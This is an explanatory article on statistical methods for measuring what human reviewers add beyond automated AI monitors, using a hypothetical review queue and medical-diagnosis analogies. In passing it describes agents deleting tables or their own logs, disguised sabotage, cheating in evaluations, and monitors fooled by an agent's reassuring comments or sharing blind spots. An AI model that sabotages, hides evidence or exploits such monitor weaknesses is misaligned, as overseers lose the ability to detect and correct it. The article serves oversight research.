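# Measuring what human reviewers add beyond automated monitors in AI oversight

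## What does it mean for a human reviewer to add something to an automated monitor?

A human reviewer adds something to an automated monitor by reporting what the monitor has not. An automated monitor is any software that scores or flags what an AI system does or produces, from a small trained classifier to a language model that reads the full record of the system's work. A human reviewer is a person who judges a case, with or without seeing the monitor's output. Because both look at the same behaviour, the reviewer will often repeat what the monitor has already reported, and those repeated findings don't count as something added.

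Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its risks call for it. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, even a careful reviewer with excellent judgement is ineffective if the monitor alone would have produced the same outcome.

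The question has become pressing because laws require human oversight while companies are automating it, and both choices assume something about how much a person contributes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard on which every legal regime relies. But according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), automated monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that AI developers deploy internally. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands.) Makers of coding agents have started to let a model approve actions that users used to approve, and Meta is shifting content moderation to AI. Part of the reason is the volume of actions to review. *Data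 Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls human approval of each action in a long task "impossible by construction". Having a person approve actions also doesn't guarantee careful review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who face one approval request after another and stop paying attention to what they approve.

### From an action to a consequence

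Suppose an agent tidying a database deletes a table nobody asked it to touch. Logging software keeps a transcript, the stored record of what the agent was asked, wrote and did. A monitor reads the transcript and gives it a score from 0 to 1, say 0.83. Because this is above the threshold the operator chose, say 0.7, the transcript is flagged and sent to a reviewer, who reads it and decides whether the deletion was harmful. In response, someone restores the table, suspends the agent, files an incident report, or does nothing.

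Pipelines differ in when, if ever, a person reviews what a monitor detects. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that detection can trigger either automated safeguards or human review, and its *Technical primer* (2026) treats both as ways of preventing harm. Some monitors block an action before it runs, which leaves no time for a person to review it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response: probes that read a model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. Except in audits, a person at the end of such a chain sees only what the earlier layers pass on.

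Developers now commonly use language models as monitors, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. A monitor may share blind spots with the system it watches, especially if a developer built both from the same model. One response is to use a trusted-model monitor, a usually weaker model that is judged unlikely to misbehave itself and checks the work of a stronger one. Such a monitor is less capable, but the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak monitor does better against a strong agent when it gets more computing time, and that the extra time helps more when the monitor can read the agent's written reasoning. monika_j and Hobbhahn list the monitor's trustworthiness and its ability to detect problems as separate claims for outside evaluators to test.

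### A queue of 10,000 transcripts

In a hypothetical review queue of 10,000 transcripts, 100 are harmful, so the base rate (the share of all cases that are harmful) is 1%. The monitor flags 80 of the 100 harmful transcripts, a catch rate of 80%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 5%. A human reviewer reads all 10,000 without seeing the monitor's output and flags 50 harmful and 198 harmless transcripts, for a catch rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 2%.

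The monitor's two rates apply to a single threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor flag more transcripts of both kinds, and raising it makes the monitor flag fewer.

Only 1% of transcripts are harmful, so most flags are false alarms. The monitor catches 80% of harmful cases, but only 80 of the 575 transcripts it flags, or 14%, are harmful. The reviewer flags 248 transcripts, of which 20% are harmful. The low base rate also makes overall accuracy a misleading way to compare the two. The reviewer is right on 97.5% of transcripts and the monitor on 94.9%, even though the reviewer misses half the harmful cases. A rule that never flags anything would be right on 99%.

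### Accuracy, information and decisions

Someone who asks whether the reviewer adds anything may be asking how accurate the reviewer is alone, whether the reviewer has information the monitor lacks, or whether the pipeline makes better decisions with the reviewer in it. The answers to these questions can differ greatly, but people often take an answer to one as an answer to all of them.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gathered data on all three. They gave each of 3,957 test items to three paid online raters and to AI models. The items came from eight datasets relevant to oversight, with tasks such as spotting deceptive models and judging whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The raters' most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet. On 12.7% of items the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong,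 so a selector that always picked the correct answer when either side had one would have reached 78.0%. The team tested rules that used confidence to choose between the human and the AI answer, in 260 configurations. Even when they picked the best rule for each configuration after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone.

The 12.7% overstates what the raters knew, because some of it is luck. On a test made up only of two-answer questions, raters who guessed at random would be right on half of the items the model got wrong. Sonnet got 34.7% of items wrong, so random guessers would correct it on about 17% of the test, more than the real raters did. They would also be wrong on half of the items the model got right, and nobody without the answer key could tell which of their changes were right. The 78.0% is therefore the highest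 score possible for a selector that already knows the correct answers.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the monitor can still add information. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), human raters were 49.9% accurate and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was 68.9% accurate, yet on 8.9% of all items the raters were right and the model was wrong. Combining the two raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points. An identical copy of the monitor, run on the same queue, would be as accurate as the original but add nothing. Different AI models also share some errors. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and those of Google's Gemini, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. The correlation between people and models was lower, at 0.41.

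What the reviewer sees before judging also matters. When the raters in the same study were given three candidate answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Anyone tracking only overall accuracy would have missed the loss of nearly half the useful corrections. The study compared conditions without isolating the cause of the drop.

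Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) make the same separation in theory. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* distinguishes a signal's value alone, the value it adds to what the other party already knows, and the loss when someone uses it badly. An ideal decision-maker is never worse off with an extra signal, because they can ignore it. People can misuse a signal, and in this model AI advice makes a person's decisions worse exactly when the loss from misuse exceeds the added value. The model has an AI advising a human, but *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes the reverse, measuring what human decisions contribute beyond the AI's predictions.

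### What the totals leave open

In the invented queue, the monitor catches 80 harmful transcripts and the reviewer catches 50, but these totals don't determine how many they catch together. If all 50 of the reviewer's catches are among the monitor's 80, the reviewer finds nothing new and the combined total is 80. If the reviewer catches all 20 that the monitor missed, plus 30 that it caught, the combined total is 100. If their errors are independent, the reviewer is equally likely to catch a harmful transcript whether or not the monitor flagged it. The reviewer would then catch 40 of the monitor's 80 and 10 of the 20 it missed, for a combined total of 90.

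| How the catches overlap | Both flag | Only the reviewer flags | Caught by at least one | Reviewer's catch rate on the monitor's misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's catches all lie within the monitor's | 50 | 0 | 80 | 0% |
| Independent errors | 40 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| Reviewer catches everything the monitor missed | 30 | 20 | 100 | 100% |

The monitor's catch rate is the same in every row, and so is the reviewer's. The rows differ in the last column, which a report on the reviewer's overall performance leaves out. The same problem arises in medicine with pairs of diagnostic tests. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree beyond chance, the second test's catch rate is higher among patients the first test flagged and lower among those it cleared.

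Multiplying the monitor's error rate by the reviewer's gives the rate at which both err only if their errors are independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that the medical literature commonly assumes independence, partly because the algebra is easier, and warns that real results may be correlated in either direction. For example, a PCR test for the coronavirus and an antibody test can disagree systematically because antibodies may take weeks to appear, by which time the infection may have cleared. For human reviewers, the more likely problem is too much agreement with the monitor. Hiding the monitor's output from the reviewer does not make their errors independent, since a well-disguised sabotage attempt is hard for both to detect. The figures from Shi and colleagues fit this. If the raters' errors had been independent of Sonnet's, the raters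 would have been right and Sonnet wrong on about 22% of items, but the observed share was 12.7%.

The overlap also determines how well human findings can test the monitor. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI tested a language-model monitor on cheating attempts that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many the monitor misses. Suppose the reviewer's 50 catches in the invented queue are used the same way. If the reviewer's and monitor's errors are independent, the monitor catches 40 of the 50, which correctly estimates its catch rate at 80%. If the monitor also caught everything the reviewer did, the estimate is 100%, even though both miss 20 harmful transcripts. AISI sensibly treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

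### Second net or confirming filter

Even when the overlap is known, the reviewer's effect depends on what the pipeline does when the reviewer and monitor disagree. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives the two simplest rules. Under the OR rule ("believe the positive"), a flag from either test is enough, so the reviewer can catch cases the monitor missed. The AND rule ("believe the negative") requires both tests to flag, so the reviewer can only confirm or dismiss the monitor's flags.

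If the monitor and reviewer make errors independently on both harmful and harmless transcripts, they will both flag about 10 of the 9,900 harmless ones (5% of 2% of 9,900). When a flag from either is enough, adding the reviewer raises catches from 80 to 90 and false alarms from 495 to about 683. When both must flag a transcript, adding the reviewer cuts false alarms from 495 to about 10, but catches fall from 80 to 40.

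The filter's flags are much more likely to be correct. A transcript with both flags is harmful about 80% of the time, compared with 14% for the monitor's flag alone and 20% for the reviewer's. An operator might reasonably require both flags before doing something drastic, such as cutting off a customer. But a reviewer who sees only flagged cases cannot catch anything the monitor missed. The reviewer can only remove flags, and in this queue removes half of the true ones. Many arrangements called human oversight work this way.

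The two roles also call for opposite kinds of reviewer. The reviewer who catches only what the monitor also catches adds nothing as a net but is the best filter in the table, keeping 50 of the 80 true flags. The reviewer who catches everything the monitor missed is the worst filter, keeping 30.

Instead of adding a second net, the operator could also lower the monitor's threshold until it catches 90 by itself. If that brings fewer than 683 false alarms, the operator can get the ten extra catches without anyone reading the 9,425 transcripts the monitor cleared.

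If we ignore the cost of the reviewer's time, whether either role is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed harmful case is compared with a false alarm. As a net, the reviewer adds 10 catches and 188 false alarms, or about 19 false alarms per extra catch, so the net helps only if a missed case is worse than about 19 false alarms. As a filter, the reviewer loses 40 catches and avoids 485 false alarms, or about 12 per lost catch, so the filter helps only if a missed case is less bad than about 12 false alarms. For an operator who considers a missed case as bad as between 12 and 19 false alarms, the monitor at its present threshold does better alone than with the reviewer in either role, even though this reviewer finds half of everything the monitor misses.

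## How is the added information measured statistically?

The methods for measuring what a reviewer adds come mostly from psychology and medicine. In the 1950s psychologists began to ask whether a new test improved on the predictions that an employer or a clinic could already make from cheaper sources. In 1963 the psychologist Lee Sechrest named this improvement incremental validity, meaning the gain in predicting a criterion when a new measure is added to existing ones. The criterion is the standard of truth against which researchers score predictions, here whether a transcript really is harmful. Hunsley and Meyer, in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (2003), recount that Sechrest wanted a clinical test to improve at the very least on brief case histories, simple biographical data and short interviews, and preferably on any cheaper test too. In AI oversight,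 the monitor's output corresponds to the case history, because the operator already has it, and the reviewer corresponds to the more expensive test being evaluated.

Few researchers acted on the demand at first. A 1984 review found only 32 qualifying studies. In that review, giving clinicians videotapes of interviews in addition to the written transcripts did not improve validity. Later textbooks warned that even a valid test is likely to add very little when an event is very rare, which matters at a base rate of 1%.

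Over the same decades, psychologists argued about whether experts or simple formulas predict better. Paul Meehl set out the debate in a 1954 book and returned to it with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in 1989. In 1986 Meehl counted about 90 comparisons, of which barely half a dozen favoured the expert even weakly. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) put the number of comparisons closer to 140. In a study of parole in Pennsylvania, for example, interviewers' ratings correlated at most 0.06 with how parolees fared over the next year, while a formula based on offence type, number of convictions and violations of prison rules reached 0.22.

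Most of these studies tested whether experts or formulas were more accurate, but a less accurate expert may still have something to add. Better evidence comes from studies that split each judgement into random inconsistency, a part that a linear formula can reproduce from the same inputs, and a consistent remainder that might be intuition. Dawes and colleagues report that the remainder was unrelated to accuracy, so the incremental validity of those experts, working from those inputs, was about zero.

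An expert's judgement can add more when the expert has information the formula lacks, or when researchers collect the judgement differently. In some of the medical studies that favoured doctors, the doctors had seen the patient, while the formula used only coded data. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, pathologists' overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to survival, but a formula that combined their nine separate ratings of each biopsy modestly predicted it. The pathologists had noticed useful information that their overall ratings didn't reflect. An oversight study that records only a reviewer's final flag could lose information in the same way.

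Dawes and colleagues found no study in which the expert saw only part of the data given to the formula. They thought that an expert who outperformed the formula under those conditions would be especially strong evidence. Such a study is easy to set up with AI transcripts, since a language-model monitor can read the whole transcript while a person reads an excerpt.

### The basic recipe

Researchers start with a sample of transcripts whose true status they know. They fit one model that predicts harm from everything the monitor reports and a second that also includes the reviewer's judgement, then compare the two on transcripts that weren't used to fit either one. Because both models include the monitor's reports, the monitor is credited with anything that both it and the reviewer noticed. The comparison uses held-out transcripts because, as Cook (2018) points out in *Quantifying the added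 value of new biomarkers*, adding a variable always appears to improve a model on the data used to build it.

The first model should use the monitor's full score. With only the flag, the model can't distinguish a score of 0.69 from one of 0.02, so a reviewer who merely recovers that difference will appear to add information that the monitor had already provided.

If the criterion is a quantity, such as the cost of the damage an agent did, the simplest measure is the change in R-squared, the share of the variation in the criterion that a model accounts for:

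ΔR² = R²(monitor and reviewer) − R²(monitor alone)

F = (ΔR² ÷ q) ÷ ((1 − R²(monitor and reviewer)) ÷ (n − p − 1))

Here n is the number of transcripts, p the number of predictors in the larger model and q the number of those that came from the reviewer. The F-test compares the gain per added predictor with the variation that remains unexplained. If the reviewer adds nothing, F will usually be near 1. In an example from Hunsley and Meyer, one measure accounts for 15% of the variation, another for 20%, and the two together for 24%. The second measure therefore adds 9 percentage points, and the other 11 of its 20 overlap with the first.

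Harm in the invented queue is a yes/no matter, and the F-test suits such outcomes badly, especially rare ones. Analysts usually turn to logistic regression, which models the odds of harm on a logarithmic scale:

log odds of harm = a + b × monitor + c × reviewer

If c is zero, the reviewer's judgement tells nothing more about the truth once the monitor's output is known, a situation statisticians call conditional independence. The likelihood-ratio test checks for this by comparing how probable each model makes the observed outcomes:

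G² = 2 × (log-likelihood with the reviewer − log-likelihood without)

When one added predictor is useless, G² exceeds 3.84 in only about 5% of large samples.

Conditional independence is easy to confuse with independent errors, but the two have nearly opposite meanings: a reviewer with independent errors who does better than chance always adds information. The queue under independent errors looks like this:

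| Monitor | Reviewer | Harmful | Harmless | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Flags | Clears | 40 | 485 | 7.6% |
| Clears | Flags | 10 | 188 | 5.0% |
| Clears | Clears | 10 | 9,217 | 0.11% |

Of the 9,425 transcripts the monitor cleared, 0.21% are harmful. The rate is about 5% among those the human reviewer flagged and 0.11% among those the reviewer also cleared. In the logistic model, the odds of harm are 49 times higher for a transcript with a human flag than for one without, whatever the monitor reported. If the true label of every transcript in the queue were known, G² would be about 182, which is too large to attribute this reviewer's contribution to chance.

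### Counting in bits

G² grows with sample size, so log loss is a better measure of how much the reviewer contributes. For each transcript, log loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to what turned out to be true. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half and 0 bits if it was 1.

Predicting from the 1% base rate alone gives a total loss of about 808 bits over the whole queue. Adding the monitor's flags reduces the loss to 541 bits, and adding the reviewer's flags reduces it to 410. The reviewer therefore removes 131 bits, roughly a quarter of the uncertainty left after the monitor's flags. Without the monitor, the same reviewer would have removed 176 bits, so some of the reviewer's information overlaps with the monitor's even though their errors are independent.

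The drop in log loss has an exact meaning. *From Association to Decision Value* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for robots, includes the short proof: the best achievable log loss without a signal, minus the best achievable with it, equals the conditional mutual information between the signal and the outcome. In the queue this is

I(truth; reviewer | monitor) = 0.0541 − 0.0410 = 0.0131 bits per transcript

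The added information is zero exactly when the reviewer's verdict and actual harm are independent given the monitor's score. Measuring it requires comparison with the best prediction that can be made from the monitor's score alone. Suppose an analyst takes a score of 0.83 to mean an 83% chance of harm, when only 14% of flagged transcripts are harmful. The model that uses only the monitor's score will then have a high log loss, and the model that also uses the reviewer's verdict may improve on it just by correcting the scale. The analyst should therefore convert the monitor's scores to realistic probabilities before measuring what the reviewer adds.

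Processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about the outcome, which also limits what a reviewer can add. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) applies this result to medical AI. If a reviewer sees only the monitor's score and summary, the reviewer's verdict has zero mutual information with the truth, conditional on that output. Such a reviewer can still make better decisions than a badly chosen threshold, but a better rule applied to the same output would do at least as well. The result is also a reason to avoid yes/no verdicts, because a flag can carry no more information than the observations behind it and will often carry less. A graded rating, or separate ratings like the pathologists', should keep more.

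### Why the ROC area can miss a useful reviewer

Many studies report the area under the ROC curve instead. The curve plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

To compute the area under the ROC curve for the queue, we need the monitor's full range of scores. If the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts follow two bell curves of equal width, the monitor's 80% catch rate and 5% false alarm rate determine how far apart the curves are, which gives an area of 0.961. Combining the reviewer's flags with the scores in the best possible way raises the area to 0.977. The increase is only 0.016, even though each human flag multiplies the odds of harm by 25, because the monitor already ranks 96% of pairs of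 harmful and harmless transcripts correctly.

A strong signal can have an unimpressive area even on its own. In *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies*, a yes/no marker with an odds ratio of 50, a catch rate of 55% and a false alarm rate of 2.4% has an area of 0.76. The reviewer in the queue has similar figures, with an odds ratio of 49 and an area of 0.74. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) defend the area as a measure of how well a model separates the two groups, but add that no value of it shows that a model is useful.

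A further problem is that DeLong's test, the usual significance test for the difference between two areas, can miss real improvements. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, simulated studies of 500 patients in which researchers added a new marker to an existing one. When the new marker was useless, a test set at the 5% level should have raised a false alarm in 5% of studies. The likelihood-ratio test came close to that rate, while DeLong's test raised false alarms in fewer than 0.6% of studies. When the two markers were equally informative and uncorrelated, the likelihood-ratio test detected the new one in about 90% of studies and DeLong's test in 36%. Vickers and colleagues also describe a published study in which body mass index clearly helped to predict high-grade prostate cancer (p = 0.001), but the area rose only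 from 0.718 to 0.725 and DeLong's test gave p = 0.6.

The problem arises because the models are nested, meaning the larger one contains everything in the smaller. If the extra predictor is useless, the two models make nearly identical predictions, and the difference between their areas does not follow the bell curve the test assumes. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* points out that DeLong's method was designed for models that are fixed before being tested on independent data. A study that follows the procedure above can therefore use it, though the small change in area will still be hard to interpret.

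A reviewer's own accuracy can also be a misleading measure of what they add. *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (2026) describes large gains from markers that perform poorly alone but correlate strongly with the standard marker within one class of cases. For example, a reviewer might be unable to recognise sabotage but able to tell when a transcript comes from an authorised security exercise. If exercises are about as common among harmful transcripts as among harmless ones, recognising them does not help predict harm by itself. But if the monitor flags nearly every exercise, recognising them helps the reviewer identify many of the monitor's false alarms.

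### An index that can credit useless predictors

Medical statisticians developed the net reclassification index (NRI) out of frustration with the ROC area. Its simplest form compares each case's predicted risk before and after the new predictor is added. The index is the share of harmful cases whose risk rose minus the share whose risk fell, plus the share of harmless cases whose risk fell minus the share whose risk rose. It ranges from −2 to 2.

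The index depends on the direction of each change and ignores its size, so anyone can raise it without learning anything. In the queue, the correct probabilities given the monitor's flag are 13.9% for flagged transcripts and 0.21% for cleared ones. Replacing them with 20% and 0.1% uses no new information, but it moves every flagged transcript up and every cleared one down. The index comes to 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, which looks like a large improvement. Yet the area under the ROC curve stays the same, and log loss worsens from 541 bits to 558.

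This mistake can happen unintentionally in real studies, because a model fitted with a useless extra predictor often has slightly exaggerated probabilities. Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, warn that large values of the index may simply reflect badly calibrated models. Another paper with the same main title shows that, even on a large independent test set, the index is likely to be positive when the new marker carries no information. Log loss does not have this fault because it is a proper measure, meaning that on average no set of wrong probabilities can beat the correct ones.

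Cook notes that calculating the index within an intermediate group can produce large and statistically significant values even when the changes are random. This version of the index is particularly tempting in oversight because operators often send people only the borderline cases.

### Giving the monitor the same number of false alarms

An operator can't use bits or areas alone to decide whether to hire reviewers. When a flag from either the monitor or the reviewer is enough, the reviewer in the queue adds 10 catches and 188 false alarms. The monitor could also have caught more if it had been allowed 188 more false alarms, so the 10 extra catches don't by themselves measure what the reviewer adds.

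The analyst therefore lowers the monitor's threshold until the monitor alone produces as many false alarms as the monitor and reviewer produce together, about 683. If the monitor's scores follow the two bell curves, it then catches 84, so the reviewer's advantage is 6 catches rather than 10. In a real study, the analyst can count the monitor's catches directly from its scores on labelled transcripts, without assuming bell curves.

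Net benefit extends this comparison to systems with different numbers of false alarms. The analyst first chooses a threshold probability t, the lowest chance of harm at which an investigation is worthwhile. Then, in the form that *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives,

net benefit = (catches ÷ n) − (false alarms ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The last term sets how much a false alarm counts relative to a missed harmful transcript. An operator who investigates anything with at least a 2% chance of harm is treating a missed harmful transcript as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare net benefit to net profit, measured in true positives instead of money. A net benefit of 70 per 10,000 transcripts is as good as catching 70 harmful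 ones with no false alarms.

| Rule at a 2% threshold probability | Catches | False alarms | Net benefit per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, present threshold | 80 | 495 | 69.9 |
| Monitor, lower threshold | 84 | 683 | 70.1 |
| Flag from either | 90 | 683 | 76.1 |
| Score and human flag combined in one model | 87 | 432 | 78.3 |

The rule in the last row is to investigate whenever the fitted model from the basic recipe gives a combined probability of harm of at least 2%. A fairly low monitor score is then enough to trigger an investigation if the human flagged the case, but the score has to be higher if the human cleared it. This rule catches more harmful cases and raises fewer false alarms than the monitor does at its present threshold. Testing only the "flag from either" rule would underrate this reviewer.

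The ranking depends on the exchange rate, so analysts usually plot net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities. They should also compare each system with the best default. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, a 2026 paper, does this by subtracting the net benefit of treating everyone or no one, whichever is higher. In the queue, the better default is to investigate nothing, which has a net benefit of zero, compared with about −102 for investigating everything.

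None of these figures includes the reviewer's time. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many cases a decision-maker would put through a perfect test to find one true case. If the operator would pay people to read at most 1,000 transcripts per harmful one found, reading all 10,000 would have to add at least 10 catches to be worth the cost. In the last row, the reviewer adds about 8. Payoff-based measures of information value extend this accounting beyond a single exchange rate.

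### When the monitor's score is noisy

All of these methods rely on the first model to account for what the monitor measures. If the monitor measures it badly, a reviewer who assesses only the same thing can still appear to add information.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49, which disappeared when the analysis controlled for recorded temperature. When it controlled instead for people's rough ratings of how hot the day felt, a correlation of 0.33 remained. In 92% of 10,000 simulations, ice cream sales appeared to predict drownings "over and above" heat, because the ratings captured only part of the heat and ice cream sales reflected some of the rest.

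Larger samples make this worse. When both measures had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences rather than noise, the calculated rate of false findings was 19% with 300 cases, 48% with 3,000 and 76% with 30,000. The rate rose even though the calculations assumed weaker correlations in the larger samples. At a reliability of 0.8, which researchers generally consider good, the rate with 30,000 cases was still 25%. The problem is usually greatest at a reliability between 0.3 and 0.7, because very noisy measures rarely produce significant results.

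A language-model monitor can easily fall in that range if its score changes from one run to the next. Suppose the monitor and the reviewer both respond to how suspicious a transcript looks, and this accounts for 36% of the variation in how severe the harm was. Each judges suspiciousness with a reliability of 0.6, and their errors are uncorrelated. One run of the monitor then accounts for 21.6% of the variation in severity, and adding the reviewer raises this to 27.0%. With 1,000 transcripts, F is about 74, which is overwhelming evidence of incremental validity, even though a second run of the monitor would have given the same improvement.

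If ten runs of the monitor are averaged before the reviewer is added, the monitor explains 33.8% of the variance and the reviewer raises this to 33.9%, a gain of about 0.2 points before rounding. With 1,000 transcripts, that gain is usually too small to detect. With 10,000, F is about 29, and the monitor's remaining noise is again mistaken for information from the reviewer.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the claim. Sechrest had already warned that a measure can show incremental validity just because it is more reliable than the measures it is compared with, and Hunsley and Meyer observe that someone who only wants better predictions may welcome the gain. The reviewer in this example does improve on a single noisy run, but that doesn't show that people notice something the monitor can't, or that a person is the cheapest way to get the improvement.

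Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that treat each score as an imperfect measure of an underlying quantity and estimate the noise from several measurements. With only one measurement, they advise repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities to see where the conclusion changes. This approach requires a much larger sample. In their simulations with heavily overlapping predictors, detecting a small unique contribution (a partial correlation of 0.1) required about 800 cases with a perfectly reliable control, 1,600 at a reliability of 0.8, and apparently tens of thousands at 0.4.

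Monitors are cheaper to rerun than questionnaires. The correlation between two runs on the same transcripts estimates the monitor's run-to-run reliability, and averaging several runs removes most of the random variation between them. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that recur in every run. For example, a monitor that always treats an agent's reassuring comments as true will be consistently wrong, with a reliability close to 1. A monitor that returns identical scores on every run will also appear perfectly reliable, so it makes sense to vary the wording of its instructions as well.

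To learn whether the reviewer's contribution goes beyond noise, a study can include a stronger monitor in the first model. If the contribution disappears, the reviewer was making up for a weak monitor, which may still be worth paying for when the operator trusts only that monitor. A study can also add a second monitor from another developer, which may catch mistakes that the first monitor makes every time. The second monitor would probably account for some but not all of what people add, since Shi and colleagues found that AI models share more errors with each other than with people.

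Any such result holds only for the monitors in the comparison. A reviewer who adds 131 bits to today's monitor might add nothing to a later, better one. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) uses a matched-pair test to address the harder question of whether an expert draws on information that no algorithm could learn from the available data.

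## Does the reviewer know anything that no monitor could learn from the same data?

A reviewer can improve on a monitor just by making better use of the same evidence. But if the reviewer knows something that the monitor's inputs leave out, no monitor trained on those inputs could replace the reviewer. ExpertTest, the matched-pair test from *Auditing for Human Expertise*, can detect such knowledge.

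The test starts from a null hypothesis:

outcome ⊥ expert's judgement | recorded inputs

The sign ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The hypothesis is again conditional independence, but given the recorded inputs instead of the monitor's output. If the data contradict it, the expert probably has information from outside the record.

How much a rejection proves depends on what the analyst conditions on. If it is the monitor's score, the test compares cases that this monitor scores the same, and a rejection shows only that the reviewer improves on this monitor. If it is all the inputs available to the monitor, a rejection applies to any monitor built on those inputs, because no such monitor can distinguish cases whose inputs are identical. Suppose a transcript shows an agent deleting its own logs, but this doesn't affect the monitor's score. A reviewer who notices the deletion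 adds information that the score lacks, but another monitor could get that information from the same transcript.

### Swapping judgements within matched pairs

For each case, the analyst needs the recorded inputs, the expert's judgement and the true outcome. The procedure is then short:

1. Pair the cases whose inputs are closest, using no case twice, until there are L pairs.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the expert's two judgements and leave everything else alone.
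3. Count the errors in the shuffled record.
4. Repeat K times, say 1,000, and find the share of shuffled records that have fewer errors than the real one, settling ties by a coin toss.

If the two cases in a pair have identical inputs and the expert had no other information, it was chance which judgement went with which case. The real record should then look like any of the shuffled ones. If almost none of the shuffled records are as accurate as the real one, the expert was telling apart cases with identical inputs.

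Take ten pairs of transcripts that match on every input:

| What the pair looks like | Pairs | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the same true status, or the reviewer judged both the same way | 4 | None |
| One is harmful, and the reviewer flagged only that one | 5 | Adds a miss and a false alarm |
| One is harmful, and the reviewer flagged only the other | 1 | Removes a miss and a false alarm |

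Only the last six pairs affect the result. Coin tosses can arrange them in 2⁶ = 64 equally likely ways. One arrangement, with the reviewer right in all six pairs, is better than the real record, and six (including the real one) tie with it. Counting each tie as half gives 4 arrangements in 64, a p-value of about 0.06. A reviewer who was right in all six would have a p-value of about 0.008. The result doesn't depend on which error the operator considers worse, because every swap that affects it changes one miss and one false alarm together.

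The argument fails when the matched transcripts differ in their recorded inputs. Suppose an agent read 40 files in one transcript and 60 in the other, and that both the risk of harm and the reviewer's suspicion rise with the number of files. The reviewer will flag the 60-file transcript more often, and that transcript will also be harmful more often, so a swap will usually make the reviewer's record worse. The result will then look like evidence of hidden knowledge, even though the reviewer used only the number of files, which is a recorded input.

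*Auditing for Human Expertise* gives a limit on how often this can happen:

chance of a false positive ≤ significance level + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1 ÷ (K + 1)

Here ε measures how far the worst-matched pair departs from a fair coin toss, and it is zero for exact matches. If the true odds in the worst pair are 51 to 49, ε is 0.01, and with 100 pairs the middle term is 0.63, so the guarantee is nearly worthless. This is a worst case, but the paper's simulations also produced false positives. When the test had to pair all 500 cases, it reported hidden knowledge every time, even though the expert had used only the three recorded inputs. Using fewer, closer pairs reduces the false positives but makes real knowledge harder to detect.

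### Emergency physicians and a bleeding score

The paper's main application is to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. Guidelines recommend using the Glasgow-Blatchford Score for this decision. It rates risk from 0 to 23 based on nine facts such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease. The study counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. It counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned with bleeding within 30 days.

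The physicians' decisions were right for 55% of patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%. Much of this gap comes from the physicians' caution, since they caught 99% of the patients who needed admission, with a false alarm rate of 76%. The score rule caught only 73% of those patients. Lowering its threshold until it also catches 99% reduces its accuracy to 53%, slightly below the physicians'.

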